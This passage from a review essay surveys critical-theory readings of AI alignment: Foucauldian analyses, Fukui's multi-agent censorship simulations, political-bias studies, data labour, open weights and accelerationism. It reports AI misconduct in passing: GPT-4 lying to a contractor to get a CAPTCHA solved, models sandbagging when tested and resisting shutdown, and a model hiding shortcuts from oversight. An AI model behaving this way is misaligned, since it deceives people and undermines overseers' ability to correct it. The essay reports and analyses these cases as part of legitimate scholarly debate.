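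But D'Amato denies that they make ChatGPT a subject. In Foucault's later work, a subject is someone whom power has shaped but who can also resist and work on themselves. ChatGPT can speak, and it can act when connected to other software. But he thinks it cannot resist, because it can only continue established patterns, and cannot work on itself, because its values don't change after training. Training also works against its becoming a subject, since contractors teach it to tell users that it is only a language model.

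D'Amato's best example is a lie GPT-4 told during a safety test in 2023. It needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps bots out of websites. It told a contractor that it was not a robot and had a vision impairment, and the contractor helped. When someone asks ChatGPT about such a lie, it responds that lying to a contractor is generally unethical. D'Amato calls this "artificial hypocrisy" and argues that the model has learned statements about ethics without connecting them to what it does.

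D'Amato's remedy is to build AI systems that can resist, because he thinks only something that could have acted otherwise can be responsible for what it did. These systems would need imagination, the ability to question their own values, and a body that feels pleasure and pain. This is close to the opposite of what safety researchers want. He concedes that he has no proof that such a system would agree with people about matters of life and death, and he relies on people to keep disciplining it for as long as necessary. That assumes discipline would still work on a system designed to resist it. He also says little about whether it is acceptable to give a machine the capacity for pain in order to train it.

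In *Do Humans and Machines Dream of Resistance?*, Ayala (2026) thinks models already resist. Foucault held that people exercise power only over free subjects and have merely a capacity to act on things, such as his ability to throw a tape recorder on the ground. Ayala replies that excluding everything non-human from the analysis of power is itself a use of power, and compares the exclusion to prejudice against other species.

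Ayala finds the resistance in how a model selects words. The network gives every possible next token a score *s*, and the software picks one at random with a probability proportional to e^(*s*/*T*), where *T* is a setting called temperature. If there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 0, the first has an 88 per cent chance at a temperature of 1, about 98 per cent at 0.5 and 73 per cent at 2. The model may therefore produce something relevant that is not quite what the user asked for, which Ayala calls "oblique generativity". It becomes political resistance only when the user insists on exact compliance and has to rewrite the request, so an artist who enjoys surprises meets no resistance from the same model.

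Ayala calls random variation political, odd as that sounds, because he thinks resistance in Foucault's sense requires no intention or consciousness, only that something forces the stronger party to adjust. That definition would include a warped door, since it forces a carpenter to adjust. He could reply that a door does not produce meaningful alternatives, but a developer can still remove the randomness by having the software always pick the top-scoring token. Ayala thinks a model without randomness would be little more than a store of fixed answers, but it would still answer questions that nobody had asked before.

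Ayala's argument is stronger for some behaviour that he discusses only briefly and says needs a separate analysis. In controlled tests, some models have deliberately underperformed when they detected an evaluation, and others have tried to avoid being shut down. Unlike random variation, this behaviour depends on someone's attempt to govern the model.

Ayala argues more broadly that people and models are now subject to the same form of power, which he calls "datapolitics". It treats both as sources of behaviour that a computer can predict and adjust in advance. A company tunes a model to give the answers users are likely to demand, and the users' conversations become data for tuning it again. Rouvroy and Berns described something similar, but Ayala objects that they left out machines. He hopes that people and machines might resist together.

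D'Amato finds that no current model resists, while Ayala finds that all of them do. They define resistance differently but hardly disagree about what the models do. The difference would matter in practice if models had interests that training could harm, but neither writer tries to show that they do.

### Constitutional training as confession

The psychiatrist Hiroki Fukui has treated sex offenders in Japan for more than twenty years. Some of them learn to explain precisely why their actions were harmful but do not change. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) argues that alignment produces a similar gap between explanation and behavior in language models. "Iatrogenesis" means harm that a treatment causes.

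Fukui's main target is constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022. Developers write a list of principles, called a constitution. A model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a principle and rewrites it, and the developers train the model on the improved version. Fukui reads this as pastoral power. Foucault described how Christian pastors governed souls through exhaustive confession of one's thoughts and an obedience so complete that it becomes part of one's character. In Fukui's reading, the model's self-criticism is the confession and its trained disposition is the obedience. Unlike a pupil who resents a school rule, a model whose character consists of the rules has no independent position from which to object to them.

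The comparison does fit the developers' hopes, since they want a model that refuses to help a poisoner because of the kind of assistant it is. But a pastor heard confession to learn what a person was hiding, and nobody knows whether a model's written self-criticism reveals anything hidden. The claim that a trained model cannot object also goes too far, as chatbots will list objections to their own principles if a user asks.

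#### The experiments

Fukui tested these ideas in 262 simulation runs across 42 combinations of model, condition and language. In each run, four AI agents lived together in an imaginary research facility for seven simulated days. At every turn an agent could speak to the group, whisper to one member or write a private monologue. The topics moved from getting acquainted to politics, sex and punishment, and on the last day the group voted on whether to expel someone.

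The first 141 runs used four commercial models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Software blocked one agent's remarks about sex. Under visible censorship, a marker replaced each remark and everyone knew why. Under hidden censorship, the remarks just disappeared. In a third condition an agent was privately told to keep quiet about sex, and in a fourth there was no censorship. Fukui measured the result with an index of "collective pathology":

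monologues + sexual words − protective words,

with each term in standard deviations from its mean.

In seven of the eight combinations of model and language, the index was higher under hidden censorship than under visible censorship. If either direction were equally likely and the results were independent, the probability of seven or more being higher under hidden censorship would be 9/256, or 3.5 per cent (7 per cent on a two-sided test). But the results are not independent, because the four models shared a room in these runs. All eight results come from only two sets of conversations, one in Japanese and one in English.

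The largest effect was for Claude in Japanese, which scored an average of 1.98 standard deviations higher under hidden censorship than under none (95 per cent confidence interval 0.96 to 4.15). This was the only one of eight such comparisons to remain significant after correction for multiple testing. GPT-4o and Grok-2 in Japanese scored higher without censorship. The groups also differed in makeup, since the uncensored groups contained four copies of one model and the censored groups were mixed. Fukui suggests that putting identical models together may be a second cause of pathology. He may be right, but the theory could then explain a rise or a fall equally well. He plans to run mixed groups without censorship, which would help to separate the effects of censorship and group makeup.

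The other 121 runs used a single model, Llama 3.3 70B, and varied its instructions. Some agents had no system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation). Others had the standard safety prompt of Meta, Llama's developer. A third group had that prompt plus six constitutional principles and an order to check every statement against them. The pathology index did not respond consistently. Fukui noticed, however, that monologues and protective words increased while sexual words decreased, and built a "dissociation" index out of that pattern:

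monologues + protective words − sexual words.

| Average dissociation index | No prompt | Safety prompt | Prompt, principles and self-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, hidden censorship | −1.69 | −0.05 | +1.72 |
| Japanese, no censorship | −1.30 | +0.22 | +1.23 |
| English, hidden censorship | −0.23 | −0.58 | +1.64 |
| English, no censorship | −2.41 | +0.23 | +1.35 |

The index rose by 1.20 to 4.24 standard deviations from the lightest instructions to the heaviest, which are very large effects. Fukui writes that the safety prompt alone changed little and suspects that the self-checking caused the rise. His averages do not fit this account well, since the index rose by at least 1.5 points at the first step in three of the four settings.

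The index is also a strange measure of dissociation. A model told to be ethical and to examine itself will probably talk less about sex, talk more about protecting people and write more private reflections, all of which raise the score. A prompt that worked exactly as intended would therefore be scored as a sign of illness. The monologues are better evidence. In an early sample of five runs under the heaviest instructions and hidden censorship, 67 per cent of monologues expressed conflict just after the agent had publicly complied, compared with none in English with no prompt. But one person did most of the coding, and a model told to monitor itself may write conflicted monologues because self-monitoring usually reads that way in its training text.

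Fukui also reports that under the heaviest instructions, hidden censorship no longer affected dissociation. He concludes that the agents had absorbed the surveillance, which made external surveillance unnecessary. But with about ten runs in each condition, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

He acknowledges many of these limits, including that he changed Llama's prompt and not its training. The last one matters for the theory because pastoral power is supposed to work without commands from outside, and rules at the top of a prompt are such commands.

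In a companion paper from the same month with the same main title, Fukui (2026) ran 1,584 simulations in 16 languages, this time registering his plans in advance. As more of the ten agents in a group received alignment instructions, the pathology index fell by 1.84 standard deviations in English and rose by 0.77 in Japanese. The English result held with other models, but the Japanese one did not. The studies are a good reason for developers to test safety instructions in more than one language. They are weaker support for Foucault, because in this paper Fukui explains the results with a different concept, the "security apparatus", which manages risks across a population, and if similar data fit both concepts, neither is needed to explain them.

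*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published by Google on 13 October 2026, describes a related effect without using this vocabulary. After a training run accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning for taking shortcuts, the model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

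### Who decides what is helpful

Peter and Devlin use Foucault's concept of power/knowledge to argue that training a model governs its users. This claim does not depend on a theory of what happens inside the model. In their account, only a few rich institutions can train a leading model. Its pretraining text contains many points of view, and alignment lets the institution choose which ones the model repeats and which it suppresses as harmful. As millions of people read the output, the institution's outlook comes to seem normal and its position grows stronger.

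Most of these steps are well supported, but the last is the hardest to establish. In the experiment with Indian and American writers, the writers absorbed some of a model's habits, but nobody has shown that this made the company behind the model more powerful. A company might also train a model to be bland to avoid losing customers, in which case the customers are influencing the company too.

Critics of "helpful, honest and harmless" complain that nobody could be against it. If a tenant asks a chatbot how to withhold rent from a landlord who won't repair the heating, answering well could cost the landlord money, while refusing could leave the tenant cold. The developer has to decide whose harm counts, and the word "harmless" hides that decision. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani et al., 2025) describes tensions of this kind between the aims, including one between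 user-friendliness and deception. For example, a chatbot that says it is delighted to help is pleasant to use, but it may be claiming a feeling it does not have.

Smart and colleagues surveyed 94 research papers on value alignment and found that most did not define values and relied on preferences instead, usually a choice between two answers. Preferences can conflict with values. For example, a gambler who values getting out of debt may still prefer the chatbot that tells him about tonight's odds. The surveyed papers date from 2016 to 2024, so the survey misses the longer statements of values that companies have published since.

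*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) uses an idea from economics to explain why better engineering will not solve value alignment. When a principal, such as a shareholder, delegates work to an agent, such as a manager, the work can go wrong because the goal was badly specified or because the principal cannot see what the agent is doing. AI researchers work on both problems. But a model also has many principals, who want different things. A chatbot that sends every question about medication to a doctor may suit the company's lawyers but fail a patient who has no doctor. LaCroix therefore wants people to ask whether a system is aligned *enough*, for whom, and at what sacrifice.

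None of this implies that companies should leave a model's values untrained. As D'Amato points out, a language model is inherently biased towards whatever is frequent in its data. A pretrained model that calls most nurses "she" is also following a norm, though nobody chose it and the people who write most online influenced it most. Peter and Devlin want to keep alignment but have more people control it.

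### Measuring a model's politics

Researchers have tried to measure whose outlook a model reproduces. Some ask it to respond to statements from the online questionnaires that tell voters which party is closest to them. Others compare its default answers with those it gives when told to answer as a supporter of each party. In one such study, GPT-4's default answers were closest to those it gave as a supporter of the Democrats in the United States, of Lula in Brazil and of Labour in Britain. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2025) reviews this research and concludes that most leading models leaned mildly to strongly left on polarised topics. The lean seems to come mainly from post-training.

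Hagendorff also says that many of the studies are poor. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions can change with the wording, and some results do not replicate. He thinks the lean must be real because so many papers report it, but their agreement is weaker evidence if they share the same weak method. Much of the research tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which have since been replaced, so it cannot show how the models of late 2026 lean.

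The result also depends on where a researcher puts the centre. Support for tax-funded healthcare is a left-wing position in the United States but is common among conservatives in Britain. Cultural comparisons don't use a single left-right scale. Peter and Devlin cite evidence that models' answers most resemble those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and that alignment increases the resemblance. Anthropic's early constitution asked Claude to consider non-Western perspectives, which suggests the company knew of the problem but doesn't show whether it had solved it.

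Hagendorff does not think the political lean is a fault. A harmless model avoids hate speech and discrimination, which progressives also oppose. An honest model accepts the evidence on climate change and vaccines, which parts of the far right reject. He also cites a study in which training models to be more truthful moved them to the left. Developers do not ask models to respect authority, loyalty or sanctity, which conservatives tend to value more. He concludes that people who want to remove the lean are arguing against alignment itself.

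Hagendorff is right that no definition of harm is neutral, but this does not make a left-leaning one inevitable. Conservatives also care about harm, and would add the harms of crime, addiction and family breakdown. Scientific evidence does not always support the left, as the record of approved genetically modified crops shows. Many political questions, such as the right rate of corporation tax, depend on neither honesty nor hate speech. Hagendorff supports his case with studies that link left-wing governments to better health and less inequality, but a conservative could accept the figures and still dispute their causes, or argue that government should have other aims too.

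His article also contains good evidence for the critics of corporate power. Meta announced in 2025 that it wanted to remove the left-wing lean from its Llama models, and Elon Musk's company xAI has presented Grok as an "anti-woke" alternative. Users who dislike one company's choices can try another's model, but both companies set out to change how their models discuss politics, and users had no vote in the decision.

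### Letting more people choose

Anthropic worked with researchers who asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and they trained a model on the result. The public's principles overlapped little with those in Anthropic's own constitution. According to Peter and Devlin, Anthropic adopted only one of the public's principles in its later models. Chalkidis thinks it was probably one about understanding and accommodating people with disabilities.

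A follower of Habermas would object that the company could ignore the outcome. Peter and Devlin also object to the method, because the organisers merged the participants' views into one set of general rules. Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to let conflicting values coexist in a model, which is difficult partly for mathematical reasons. Suppose three equal groups of raters rank answers A, B and C to a question about assisted dying. The first group prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Two thirds of the raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No reward model that gives each answer a single score can represent these preferences, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, which doesn't show that two thirds of the raters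 prefer one answer to the other in every pair.

One solution is to train different models for different groups. A developer could do this with PRISM, a dataset that records which answers 1,500 people preferred along with who they were. But a model that closely fits its user's values may never show her a good argument against them, and somebody still has to decide which values are unacceptable.

Peter and Devlin would rather fit a model to a particular use. They contrast a chatbot that advises voters, which has to represent every party fairly, with a computer game character, which may be a villain and would be ruined by constant fairness. Their approach is more practical than looking for values that suit everyone, and developers can already adapt models whose weights are public. It is less helpful for a general assistant, which may have to both advise voters and play villains.

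Companies can also publish their rules, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In an earlier version, OpenAI tried to cover every reason for a model to refuse a request, and declared its support for "intellectual freedom". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the document as part of an effort to keep control of AI out of the hands of a few. Outsiders can quote a published rule against the company that wrote it, which they could not do with the private judgments of 40 contractors, but publication does not give them any say in the next version.

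OpenAI published a substantial revision of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it dropped much of its detailed guidance on style and organised the rest around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI argued that more capable models need judgment in situations its instructions don't cover, and it is exploring ways to teach them why the principles matter. This is closer to pastoral power than anything in Fukui's simulations, because the company wants models to understand the reasons behind its rules as well as follow them. It is also harder for outsiders to check whether a model acts on these values. A journalist can test whether a model refuses what a rule requires it to refuse, but she and OpenAI could disagree about whether the same answer showed care,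 and OpenAI would use its own judgment when training the next model.

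## Data, labour and ownership

OpenAI can rewrite its Model Spec without asking its users because it owns the models that the document describes. Materialist critics, most of them influenced by Karl Marx, think this ownership is the main source of power over AI, and that a company's choice of values for its chatbot follows from that ownership. Links' *The silent bomb*, a 2026 essay in a socialist journal, grants that AI speeds up drug research and helps doctors catch diseases early. It objects to who owns the systems, who directs them and whose interests they serve.

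This puts the materialists at odds with Foucault, who denied that anyone possesses power. A data centre has a legal owner, who can sell it, switch it off or turn a customer away. Foucault could reply that ownership is also a relation between people, which courts enforce. But his followers still have to explain why the same few companies are repeatedly the stronger party.

### Behaviour as raw material

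Shoshana Zuboff, a retired Harvard Business School professor, uses "surveillance capitalism" for the business of recording people's behaviour and selling predictions about it. In *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* (2019), she traces it to Google. The company had always logged what people searched for. Its staff first treated the logs as waste, then used them to improve the search engine, which benefited the users who supplied the data. In 2001, after the dot-com crash, investors wanted revenue, so Google began using the logs to choose which advertisements to show with each search, and charged advertisers for the better match. Its revenue rose from $86 million that year to $3.2 billion in 2004.

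Zuboff uses the term "behavioural surplus" for the data that a company collects beyond what it needs to run its service. The users who provide this data are a source of raw material, rather than the customers or the product. Because better predictions need more, and more varied, data, a company that started by collecting data from searches soon wants to collect it from microphones in people's homes.

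Companies can also change the behaviour they predict. In *Big other* (2015), Zuboff cites a suggestion by Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, that a lender could keep a borrower's car from starting if the monthly payments stopped. This would remove the room an ordinary loan leaves for a phone call and some trust. She concludes that power once came from owning the means of production and now comes from owning "the means of behavioral modification".

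Zuboff used Bentham's panopticon as a central metaphor in the 1980s but now finds it "prosaic". Bentham's prisoner chooses to behave and can stop when he leaves the building. She thinks people surrounded by sensors eventually lose that choice and simply respond to stimuli. This claim is the weakest part of her theory. The people who switched search engines after Snowden's revelations were still choosing. The advertising business also doesn't need much control over anyone. If better predictions raise the share of people who click on an advertisement from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent, a company paid by the click earns 50 per cent more, even though 98.5 per cent of people still ignore the advertisement.

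The theory fits chatbots only in part, because paying subscribers are customers again. But most users pay nothing, and in early 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. People tell chatbots things they would not type into a search engine, so the surplus could be much richer.

### Whether taking data is colonial

In *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* (2022), Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias object that Zuboff treats surveillance capitalism as a recent American deviation that regulators could correct. They start its history five centuries ago, with the European seizure of land, resources and labour that helped to pay for industrial capitalism.

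Couldry and Mejias had set out their alternative in an earlier article, *Data colonialism* (2018). In their account, a company gets people to do ordinary things, such as messaging a sister, on a system it controls. It treats the record of this activity as unclaimed, much as colonisers declared inhabited land empty, and turns it into something it can sell. Other scholars had used "data colonialism" as a metaphor, but Couldry and Mejias insist that the colonial element is "real, not metaphorical". They think this seizure of data could prepare the way for a new kind of capitalism, as historical colonialism did for an earlier kind.

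Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac make a narrower argument in *Decolonial AI* (2020) about how colonial hierarchies survive in algorithms after colonial rule has ended. One example is the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which tested its tools on elections in Nigeria and Kenya, where voters' data had less legal protection. Mohamed worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and the paper proposes remedies an AI company could adopt, such as designing systems with the people they affect. Researchers can check the argument case by case by finding out where a company tests its products and what rights people have there, while it is much harder to say what would count against the idea that all data collection is a land grab.

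The obvious objection to comparing data collection with colonialism is that colonialism involved conquest and killing. In the Congo Free State, soldiers enforced rubber quotas by shooting and mutilating villagers. A man whose phone records his walk to work has lost some privacy, but nobody has taken his home or maimed him. Zuboff writes, "We are the native peoples now", but her "we" includes well-paid Californians who live on land that settlers took from native peoples. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, who favours a decolonial approach himself, argues that people who see colonialism in every unequal relationship between countries end up treating formerly colonised nations as helpless victims.

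Couldry and Mejias (2019), in *Making data colonialism liveable*, argue that the methods, intensity and scale of dispossession have changed since historical colonialism, but the drive to acquire resources that capital can exploit has not. That motive is not unique to colonialism, since a fishing fleet has it too. Colonialism was distinctive because people could not refuse. The word "colonialism" therefore seems more apt for a refugee who must give an iris scan to receive food than for someone who could easily have used a different map.

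### Machines that copy the division of labour

The Italian philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli is more interested in work than in data. According to his "labour theory of automation", managers first divide a job into simple steps, and engineers then build a machine that copies the division.

His main historical example is a set of logarithm tables. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony divided the calculations among a few mathematicians and a large number of clerks who could only add and subtract. The clerks used difference tables, in which each row lists the differences between neighbouring numbers in the row above, so they never had to multiply. In a table of the cubes up to 125, the rows end in 125, 61, 24 and 6. To get the next cube, a clerk adds 6 to 24 to make 30, 30 to 61 to make 91, and 91 to 125 to make 216. Once the work consisted of additions, the English inventor Charles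 Babbage could design a machine, the Difference Engine, to do it.

Babbage also noticed that an employer who divides a job can buy exactly the amount of skill that each part needs. Suppose it takes ten hours to check a chatbot's medical answers, but only two of those hours require a doctor. A doctor at $100 an hour would charge $1,000 for the whole job. If someone on $15 an hour does the other eight hours, the bill falls to $320.

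*The Automation of General Intelligence* (Pasquinelli, 2023) extends the theory to neural networks. Frank Rosenblatt, the psychologist who designed an early one in the 1950s, borrowed statistical tools from psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities, which schools and employers used to rank people. Pasquinelli concludes that machine learning automates the instruments that once graded workers. He similarly reads Foucault's barracks and hospitals as places where discipline went together with measuring people's productivity. *Vectors for Workers* (Pasquinelli, 2025) separates theories of how technology shapes people's sense of themselves from theories of how production is organised, and places Foucault's followers in the first group. Pasquinelli wants to combine the two approaches, but he starts from production.

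Pasquinelli's theory that AI copies the division of labour fits delivery apps well. As he points out, software there replaced the manager who assigned the jobs, while the couriers remained and grew in number. The theory is less suited to a model that improves by testing its proofs against a checker, because the model may find a proof that no group of workers was ever organised to produce. Pasquinelli could correctly reply that people wrote the axioms and the earlier proofs, but that supports only the much weaker thesis that AI depends on past human work.

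Later developments have also contradicted some of Pasquinelli's claims. In his 2025 lecture he said that language models were increasingly struggling because of model collapse, but the models that followed were far more capable. On the web page for his book *The Eye of the Master*, he calls the idea that AI may become autonomous "pure fantasy". He is right if autonomy means independence from human labour and capital. But agents now carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, and even *The silent bomb*, which shares much of his politics, mentions AI systems that slipped out of control and attacked other systems.

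The media theorist Gary Hall suspects that the theory in Pasquinelli's book leaves too little to discover. His *30-Second Book Review No.3* parodies the book as the output of a prompt telling its author to settle the politics of AI in advance with a nineteenth-century theory. Hall is a little unfair to the historical research, but he does identify a habit, since Pasquinelli can describe whatever a new model does as the next stage in the automation of labour.

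### From a scraped page to a subscription

In June 2025 an American judge, William Alsup, ruled that Anthropic did not need authors' permission to train AI models on their books, but that it had no right to build a library of copies downloaded from pirate sites. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. People whose blogs and forum posts were used to train AI models have mostly received nothing.

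The company then needs people to label text and compare the model's answers. It often hires them through a contractor, which keeps part of the fee. In 2023 TIME reported that OpenAI had agreed to pay the firm Sama $12.50 an hour for work in Kenya. The workers, who read descriptions of sexual abuse and violence, took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour.

American raters earn more, but not much more. The Guardian's *How thousands of ‘overworked, underpaid’ humans train Google's AI to seem smart* (2025) describes people who rated Google's models for the contractor GlobalLogic. Pay started at $16 an hour, or $21 for the more specialised "super raters", and one worker's time limit for a task fell from 30 minutes to 15. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), by the Communications Workers of America union and the campaign group TechEquity, surveyed 160 American data workers. The median respondent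 earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. The union wants to organise these workers, and the respondents chose to take part rather than being randomly sampled, but the hourly pay is close to what the Guardian reported.

Finally, the company sells access to the model for, say, $20 a month. Someone earning $15 an hour must work an hour and twenty minutes to afford it, and may well need it. Pasquinelli observes that workers now pay for tools that automate part of their own jobs. At that wage, a rater who spends ten minutes comparing two answers receives a single payment of $2.50. The comparison can influence the answers millions of people receive, and the company keeps the income from the model for as long as it sells.

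In its simplest form, the materialists' complaint also applies to a bricklayer, who gets paid once for a house that the landlord rents out for decades, so it is an argument about capitalism more than about AI. The subscription price doesn't show how much the raters contribute to profit, because it also has to cover chips, electricity and engineers. Griziotti (2026), in *How to Survive Artificial Intelligence*, an essay hostile to the industry, concedes that the industry's economic model is "far from consolidated".

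Engineers have more bargaining power than annotators. In 2018 Google employees pressed the company to give up Project Maven, a contract with the US military. Reis (2025) argues in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* that such employees matter because governments have reasons to rely on powerful AI companies instead of restraining them. Reis leaves annotators out of the proposal. A contractor can replace a rater within days, and developers increasingly use AI models to do the rating.

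### Music for an audience of bots

David Berry, who works in the Frankfurt School's tradition, uses "computational capitalism" to mean an economy that makes money by capturing people's creative and mental abilities in software. His *Synthetic media and computational capitalism* (2025) describes how entrepreneurs use software to compose endless background music, then set up fake accounts to play it around the clock and collect payments from Spotify and similar services. The scheme shows that such an economy can make money with hardly any people composing or listening. Berry cites an estimate that up to 10 per cent of streams in 2021 may have come from artificial listening.

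Berry calls this a closed circuit, but the money in it comes from real subscribers. Streaming services have usually divided a pool of revenue according to each track's share of plays. If the pool holds $100 million and bots account for a tenth of the plays, the bots' owners take $10 million that would otherwise have gone to real musicians. This looks more like theft than a new way of creating value.

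The example does help explain Berry's quarrel with Baudrillard. A reader of Baudrillard would notice that the songs are copies without an original and that the audience is a simulation. Berry wants critics to go further and study the training data, software, labour and payments together. He is less persuasive when he claims that people's consciousness is becoming partly synthetic. His evidence includes "trance-like addiction" to TikTok and the spread of fake news, both of which have more ordinary explanations.

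### Concentration and open weights

Pasquinelli expects AI to tend towards monopoly, because it draws on a whole society's knowledge and only a few companies, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent, can host the largest models. The rising cost of training supports his prediction. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027.

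Prices for users, by contrast, have fallen. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Some prices have fallen even faster. Scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

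The two trends are compatible. If both continued for two years, a task that costs $100 today would cost about 60 cents, while a $1 billion training run would be replaced by one costing $5.8 billion. Fewer companies could then afford to build the best models, even though almost anyone could afford to use what today's best models can do.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a bigger problem for the monopoly thesis. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back or watch what people do with their copies. The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026, and Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65 per cent of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5,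 which passed 85 per cent. The best open models come from China and are some months behind the leading closed ones.

A model that is free to download can still require expensive hardware to run. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion parameters fill two terabytes of memory, or 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Developers can compress the weights, but most people would still rent the hardware, quite possibly from Amazon, which can profit from a model it gives away. "Monopoly" is the wrong word for the use of AI, where buyers have many suppliers and falling prices, and it is too strong for the most advanced models, which several companies compete fiercely to build. The materialists are more convincing when they say that very few organisations own the computing power on which all the others depend.

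### Distillation and the meaning of "extraction"

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer might send the stronger model a million questions, save the answers and train its own model to predict them, much as it would pretrain on scraped web pages. The main difference is that a model, rather than people, wrote the text.

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers' use of outputs to build competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard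 technique in talks that July. An unnamed American official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American models, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Many writers will find it hard to sympathise with the American companies. Zuboff defines extraction as "a one-way process, not a relationship", in which a company takes without consent and gives nothing back. If consent is the test, scraping a blog and distilling a chatbot against its owner's terms are both extraction. But the distiller gives more back than the scraper, because a developer who buys access to a model has at least paid for the answers. The comparison with stolen land fits neither case very well. A farmer who loses a field can't plant it, whereas the blogger still has her posts and OpenAI still has its model, though both may lose income.

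The companies can reasonably reply that a model trained on a novel seldom replaces that novel, whereas a distilled chatbot competes directly with the one it learned from. This argument is stronger against novelists than against illustrators, some of whom, Berry notes, now spend their time choosing among generated images instead of drawing.

Under American law, a blogger has copyright in her posts but no contract with the company that scraped them. The company probably has no copyright in its chatbot's answers, because a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 that a copyrighted work needs a human author. It therefore depends on its terms of service, which bind its customers but not someone who finds the answers on a public web page.

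A materialist would say that people call copying theft when it hurts the owners of capital and innovation when it benefits them. The dispute partly supports this, since security agencies spoke up for the AI companies while authors had to hire lawyers. But the authors did win $1.5 billion, and the US government's concern is at least as much about China as about property. The term "colonialism" doesn't clarify the parties' roles much either. If DeepSeek trains on the output of an American model that was trained on a Kenyan blogger's writing, it is hard to describe the Chinese company as colonised, and neither company has paid the blogger. She may benefit more from DeepSeek, which has published the weights of its best-known models, if she has access to a computer large enough to run them.

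## Systems that no one directs

Materialist critics hold the owners of AI responsible for what it does to people. But an owner who answers to investors and has to keep up with rivals may feel little control. Some writers have concluded that nobody directs the process, and they disagree about whether to encourage it, take it over or try to stop it.

### "Accelerate the process"

Much of this argument goes back to a paragraph in *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), where Deleuze and Guattari ask what path remains for a revolutionary. The economist Samir Amin had advised poor countries to withdraw from the world market. Deleuze and Guattari wonder whether to go further "in the movement of the market" instead, and they borrow a phrase from Nietzsche, "accelerate the process".

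Deleuze and Guattari mean the movement of deterritorialization, which loosens people and things from fixed places, customs and roles. A textile mill that draws villagers off the land deterritorializes them. It may then tie them down again with a wage, a rented house and a foreman, which Deleuze and Guattari call reterritorialization. They thought capitalism did both, so a sympathetic reader can take the paragraph as advice to push the loosening past the point where capitalism can contain it. Marx had made a similar argument in an 1848 speech, when he favoured free trade because he expected it to sharpen class conflict and hasten the revolution.

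The British philosopher Nick Land kept the loosening and treated the tying down as an obstacle. Land's *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* explains the difference in terms of feedback. A thermostat works by negative feedback, turning the heating down when the room gets too warm. Capitalism works by positive feedback, because commerce pays for industry and industry gives commerce more to sell. In Land's account, this circuit has no purpose except to grow, and mankind is "its temporary host, not its master". According to d'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, Land has long believed that "capitalism is AI". In a 1993 essay, Land described the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future".

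The idea of an invasion from the future has a more modest version, in which markets process information and reward whatever makes them expand, whether or not it helps anyone, and automation lets them do this with fewer people. Unlike the literal version, it does not require causes that come after their effects.

Tuomas (2022), in *Akseleracijos ekstazė*, a Lithuanian study of Land's philosophy, points to a 1988 essay in which Land encouraged a feminist revolt against capital. Land took capital's side in the early 1990s as he drew more heavily on Deleuze and Guattari, whom Tuomas thinks he read selectively. They had written that their "machines" were not cybernetic ones, and in 1980 they warned that deterritorialization could also do harm, a warning Land dismissed. Tuomas grants that automation gives Land's picture of capital some basis but doubts that capital has broken free of people. Wark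 (2017), in *On Nick Land*, observes that Land imagined AI in the 1990s as an alien that people hold as property but never pursued the question of who owns it.

### Left, right and "effective"

Benjamin Noys, a critic of these ideas, coined the word "accelerationism" around 2010 for the belief that if capitalism produces the forces that will dissolve it, radicals should want more capitalism. In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams adopted the name for the left in their "Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics". They separated technology from capitalism and wanted to speed up technology to get beyond capitalism. Williams complained in e-flux, an art journal, that the capitalism Land admired now produced little more than "marginally improved consumer gadgetry", and that capital alone would not deliver a new kind of society. His remark about gadgets looks less accurate now, but his point about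 capital does not depend on it.

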